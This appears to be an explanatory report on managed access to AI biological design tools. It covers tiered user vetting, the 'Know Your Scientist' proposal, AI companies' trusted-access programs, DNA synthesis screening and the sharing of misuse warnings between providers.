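- **Users who need a reason** also prove their identity more firmly, with a video call or government identification, for example. The developer looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks or a company with a relevant mission. They may also have to complete training on preventing misuse.
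- **Users who need a specific project** also provide documents such as a grant or evidence of institutional oversight. The developer can contact a colleague who knows about the project.

Carter and Butchello took much of their approach to checking users from companies that make DNA to order, which have checked their customers for years. They offer the checks as examples and leave room for judgment, since a legitimate researcher might have no publications yet.

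The developer also needs rules for what happens after a download. The license should allow users at level 2 to share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and should prohibit sharing at levels 3 and 4. A license cannot stop someone from copying a file, but it makes clear who broke the rules. A developer can avoid the problem by letting users work with the weights only on a protected server.

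Checking hundreds of applicants by hand takes staff, and a university group that built a tool with a three-year grant may not have them. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms that host many tools and vet users once.

### "Know Your Scientist"

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a system modeled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. A bank verifies who its customers are, refuses those on sanctions lists, and monitors transactions for patterns that do not fit the customer. Know-your-customer checks are the first part of this process, and the November 2026 chip rule pushes data centers toward similar checks.

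The argument for checking users starts from the difficulty of judging a biological tool by its output. A developer can block certain keywords, but users can rephrase their requests. Comparing new sequences with those of known pathogens misses harmful designs that do not resemble any of them. Reliably predicting from a sequence whether a new protein would be harmful would solve the problem, but nobody can do that yet.

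Screening also produces false alarms. Suppose a tool has 50,000 users, five of whom intend harm, and a program flags four of those five along with 2% of everyone else. Reviewers would have to investigate about 1,000 innocent people to find the four. Feldman and colleagues therefore combine screening with information about the user, in three tiers.

**Tier I is institutional gatekeeping.** A researcher applies through a university, company or government laboratory, which confirms their identity and role and vouches for the proposed use. The developer or other host of the tool decides which institutions to trust, and can be stricter for riskier tools. Anyone on a government sanctions list or convicted under biological weapons laws would be refused. An institution can sponsor an outsider, such as a visiting or independent researcher, but becomes responsible for that person.

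**Tier II is output screening.** The host still checks designs for similarity to known pathogens or hazardous functions, but treats a match as a reason to ask questions. A researcher developing influenza vaccines will produce sequences that resemble influenza proteins, so a reviewer can let the work continue. The same output from someone who claimed to study mitochondria would get a closer review. If users' declared projects explain 95% of the false alarms in the example above, reviewers have about 50 left to investigate.

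**Tier III is behavioral monitoring.** The host looks at a user's activity over months. Several minor oddities together can justify a review even if none would alone. A person decides whether to suspend access.

The tiers depend on each other. An attacker who claimed to be developing an influenza vaccine would pass the comparison in Tier II, so it matters whether an institution has confirmed that the vaccine project exists.

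Other specialists put more trust in screening. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends, among other measures, automatically filtering the inputs and outputs of biological design tools. Feldman and colleagues also use filters, but they object to relying on a filter to make the decision.

The main penalty for an institution that repeatedly vouches for the wrong people is that all its staff could lose access, which gives a university a strong reason to check applicants properly. However, hosts may be reluctant to impose this penalty on a large customer, because thousands of scientists could then lose their tools over one dishonest employee.

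American laboratories and the government already divide responsibility in a similar way. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates dangerous pathogens and toxins, the government decides which agents to control and which people to bar, and registered laboratories manage daily access. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a federal agency could also vet users of the riskiest AI models, though they expect vetting to be the hardest part to set up.

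### One researcher's account

Suppose Inês Duarte, a fictional researcher at a fictional institute in Porto, is developing a gene therapy for inherited blindness. She wants to use a hosted tool that designs variants of a virus used to deliver such therapies. The tool is level 3 in the NTI framework, and its host uses the NTI levels and the three tiers together.

1. **Application.** Duarte applies through her institute, which confirms that she works there and has a grant for the project. The host checks that it trusts the institute and that she is not on an exclusion list. Using the tool through an API requires little more. If she wanted to download it, she would also have to prove her identity and show a reason for needing the full model.
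2. **Declared purpose.** She describes the therapy and expects to request about 500 designs a month.
3. **First alert.** Some of her designs resemble proteins from a virus. A reviewer reads her project description, sees that this is exactly what the project involves, and closes the alert.
4. **Second alert.** Eight months later, her account requests 6,000 designs in a week, mostly at night in Porto and from another country. They concern a protein that has nothing to do with blindness. The host holds the results and contacts the institute, which calls her.

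Duarte might have started a collaboration abroad and automated her work. In that case she should have updated her project description, but she can do so now and continue. Or she might have lent her password to a student, who needs his own account. If she knows nothing about the requests, someone has probably stolen her account.

The table lists the signs that could reveal a borrowed account or a changed purpose. The host can see some of them and the institute others.

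| Sign | Who can see it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Logins from two distant places at once | Host | Remote access through another network |
| Sudden jump in requests | Host | Automated analysis |
| Designs unrelated to the declared project | Host | New collaboration |
| Grant or project has ended | Institute | Follow-up work |
| User has left the institute | Institute | Delay in closing the account |

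A change of purpose is harder to detect than a borrowed account because the same person still logs in from the same office. The host can only compare her requests with the purpose she declared. This works if Duarte wrote "gene therapy for inherited blindness", but much less well if she wrote "biomedical research", which would cover almost anything.

If Duarte herself intended harm and stayed close to her declared project, the host and the institute might both fail to notice. Feldman and colleagues concede that slow, careful misuse by a genuine researcher is hard to detect.

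### Access programs in use

Some developers of biological tools limited access before these proposals appeared, often partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use, through its servers, a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Users with academic or other noncommercial affiliations can also download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 protein model through an API and has published a smaller version for academic research.

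Large AI companies face a related problem because their general models can now do skilled biological work. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic does not make that ability generally available in its most capable model.

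**OpenAI** has separate programs for its general and specialized models. Organizations apply to use the general models for biology through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove their identity and describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Customers may pursue only the activities in their approved application, and must report material changes. They must also name a person responsible for insider threats and for overseeing use of the program, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorized access.

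GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for the life sciences. It launched in April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States, and OpenAI opened it to eligible organizations worldwide in September, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) records. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers:

- Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. It has stricter monitoring.
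- Research is for more advanced work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organization with Discovery access has to pass another review to get it.

Approval covers only the organization's own authorized staff, who may not share their credentials or offer the model to outsiders through a product. Approval of one laboratory does not extend to the rest of its university, so a university email address is not enough to get access.

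According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that intervene in risky areas. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is limited to vetted organizations. Biologists apply for access through the Life Sciences Verification Program. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor safety.

The safeguards only slightly reduce performance in general science. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, but a broad test is weak evidence of how much the safeguards hinder a working virologist. Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists*, from August, that Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries. The company was setting up an access program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants.

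Anthropic has also loosened its filters. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that the company rewrote the rules its classifiers use to separate ordinary biology from dangerous topics. These classifiers are small AI systems that flag risky requests. Fable 5 requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent to a less capable model. Anthropic's reason is similar to the argument in *Know Your Scientist*, that people with bad intentions can make a dangerous request look like ordinary research. The company therefore plans to serve professionals in those fields by vetting them.

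**Google DeepMind** has emphasized partnerships. In July 2026 it launched a "bioresilience" program with its sister company Isomorphic Labs to help governments and researchers prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind had built more than 15 partnerships over the previous year.

All three companies support the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced in October 2026. The lab will be an independent nonprofit that uses AI to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the government's description of what each partner will provide:

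| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations; it "will look to provide" trusted access to its models |
| Basecamp Research, a British AI company | Access to its biological models, and expertise |

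Each company deals with one institution whose purpose and backers are public, so vetting is much simpler than it would be for thousands of separate laboratories. The institution will still have to control which of its staff and partners use the models.

### Screening when someone orders DNA

A harmful design is only a file until someone makes the biological material. Most researchers order DNA from specialist companies, so those companies have a chance to stop a dangerous order, whatever tool produced the design.

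Suppliers that screen orders compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, then check the customer. If nothing matches, good practice is to confirm that the customer has an institutional affiliation. If there is a match, the supplier examines the customer much more closely and often asks for documents about the institution and signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello note that this goes further than their own checks for level 4 tools. The difference makes sense because the supplier ships physical material.

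The US government has promoted screening of DNA orders and customers mainly through research funding. Under a 2024 Biden administration framework, federally funded scientists were to buy DNA from suppliers that did this screening. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Two months later, his administration's AI Action Plan called for mandatory screening, with data sharing among suppliers and enforcement tied to federal research funding.

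The plan itself did not require suppliers to do anything. mHealthSpot's *OpenAI and Anthropic join push to block AI-assisted bioweapons development* reports that some suppliers check orders against databases of dangerous pathogens while others do not. A customer refused by a supplier that checks can therefore try one that doesn't. The article describes a letter in which AI company executives and biosecurity researchers argue that AI makes this gap more dangerous.

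Screening by sequence has the same weakness as screening a model's output, because it works best for threats that are already on a list. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that efforts to expand the lists could quickly fall behind. Microsoft published a study in *Science* testing how well screening handles sequences that AI tools have altered. Some of the data and tools could have helped people get around screening, so Microsoft and the biosecurity organization IBBIS released them under tiered access.

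Checking the customer is more robust because it does not depend on recognizing the sequence. It would make sense for a DNA supplier to ask which project an order is for, as the host of a design tool does. Supplier checks do not cover laboratories that make their own DNA, which is one reason the United States controls exports of some synthesizers and their software.

### Tools that are already public

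Managed access does nothing about a model that anyone can download. Feldman and colleagues say so and conclude that developers of the tools they want to protect must not publish them. RAND, an American research institute, published a report on AI and biological weapons in August 2026. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that she worries more about open tools and data than about company ones, which are mostly proprietary already.

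The best reply is that future tools matter more, because developers can still decide how to release them. New measurements of how pathogens behave are scarce, and a model trained on them may do things that no public model can. Guerra proposes tiered access to the data most useful for misuse, so that legitimate scientists can still work with it.

Managed access conflicts with how biologists publish. Most journals and many funders require researchers to make their data and tools openly available so that others can check and extend the work. Peer reviewers could get full access through a managed platform, but a scientist who wants to build on a restricted model years later will depend on whoever runs the platform then. That is a substantial burden on the whole field, justified only if developers limit the restrictions to the few tools at the higher risk levels.

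### Researchers without a well-known institution

Checks on legitimacy tend to favor people at rich, established institutions. A new laboratory in Malawi may have no website, few publications and no biosafety committee, though it might have a more urgent use for a vaccine design tool than a famous university. Carter and Butchello's interviewees asked for flexible criteria and for a person, rather than an automated check, to judge unusual cases. Some scientists may also hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could cost them funding or make them targets of intimidation.

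Hosting partly answers this objection. A scientist needs powerful computers and technical skill to run a downloaded model, but little more than an internet connection to use an API. Under the NTI framework, anyone could use a hosted tool at levels 1 and 2, so most of the world's biologists might have better access to these tools than to open models they cannot run.

However, hosting does not help applicants who are rejected. *Know Your Scientist* is stricter than the NTI framework, because researchers without an institution need one to sponsor them. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people outside research institutions to use the most powerful tools independently. That is reasonable for the riskiest models, but it leaves hosts free to ignore institutions they have never heard of. A fair system would need a way to add new institutions and a right of appeal. Feldman and colleagues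 leave the appeals process to the hosts.

Commercial programs have their own barriers. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at American universities, and others have to apply under a business agreement. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

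### Governments and RAND's layered strategy

A government that wants a biological weapon can set up a respectable institute to vouch for its scientists, or cheaply train its own design tool. RAND's August report (2026) similarly concludes that access controls in general might stop individuals with few resources but may have no effect on well-funded groups.

RAND proposes combining nine measures. Its researchers examined what different kinds of attacker could do at each step toward a weapon, and looked for measures that would make each step harder. They concentrated on attacks at least ten times as deadly as the COVID-19 pandemic. The measures aim to limit access to dangerous information, make materials harder to obtain, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. Preparing for outbreaks helps deter attackers because a country that can contain a disease quickly is a less attractive target.

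Layers of checks are most useful if they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each independently stopped half of all attempts would let through one attempt in eight. But a government that can create a convincing institute could use it to pass the checks of both an AI company and a DNA supplier, so the second check would add little. Managed access is therefore mainly a defense against individuals and small groups, while detection and deterrence matter more against governments.

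Feldman and colleagues are a little more optimistic. They argue that banks have learned to find criminals behind complicated ownership structures, and that hosts of biological tools could do the same. But a front company leaves a record of transactions when it moves money, while a government institute that mostly does genuine research might leave no record that looks suspicious.

### Providers that do not share warnings

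Someone could use one company's AI model, another's design tool and a third's DNA, and each company would see only a small, ambiguous part of the activity. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND concluded that such signals can form a recognizable pattern when analyzed together. Analyzing them together requires a central system for sharing information, which no single company can provide.

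A rough calculation shows the potential. Suppose 100,000 honest researchers use the same three services, and each service sees something slightly odd about 1% of them. Each would have 1,000 people to consider. If the oddities were independent, the expected number of honest researchers flagged by all three would be

100,000 × 0.01³ = 0.1.

A user flagged by all three services would deserve serious attention if the warnings were independent, but a vaccine researcher may trigger warnings from all three for the same innocent reason. Pooling the warnings would still shorten the list of users to review, though someone would have to check each person's declared project.

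Feldman and colleagues propose a simpler measure, a shared list of people and institutions that have lost access because of misuse. Without such a list, a user expelled by one host can go to a competitor, and hosts may hesitate to expel anyone for fear of losing business. American banks already report suspicious activity to the government and may share some information with each other.

A shared list would reveal only people a host had already caught. It would also make mistakes more serious, since a researcher wrongly expelled by one company could lose access everywhere. Pooling weaker warnings, as RAND suggests, could catch people earlier, but would mean sharing information about many scientists who have done nothing wrong, including unpublished research that their competitors would like to see. To limit this, a neutral body could receive only the name, the type of warning and the date,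 and ask for details only when several providers have reported the same person.
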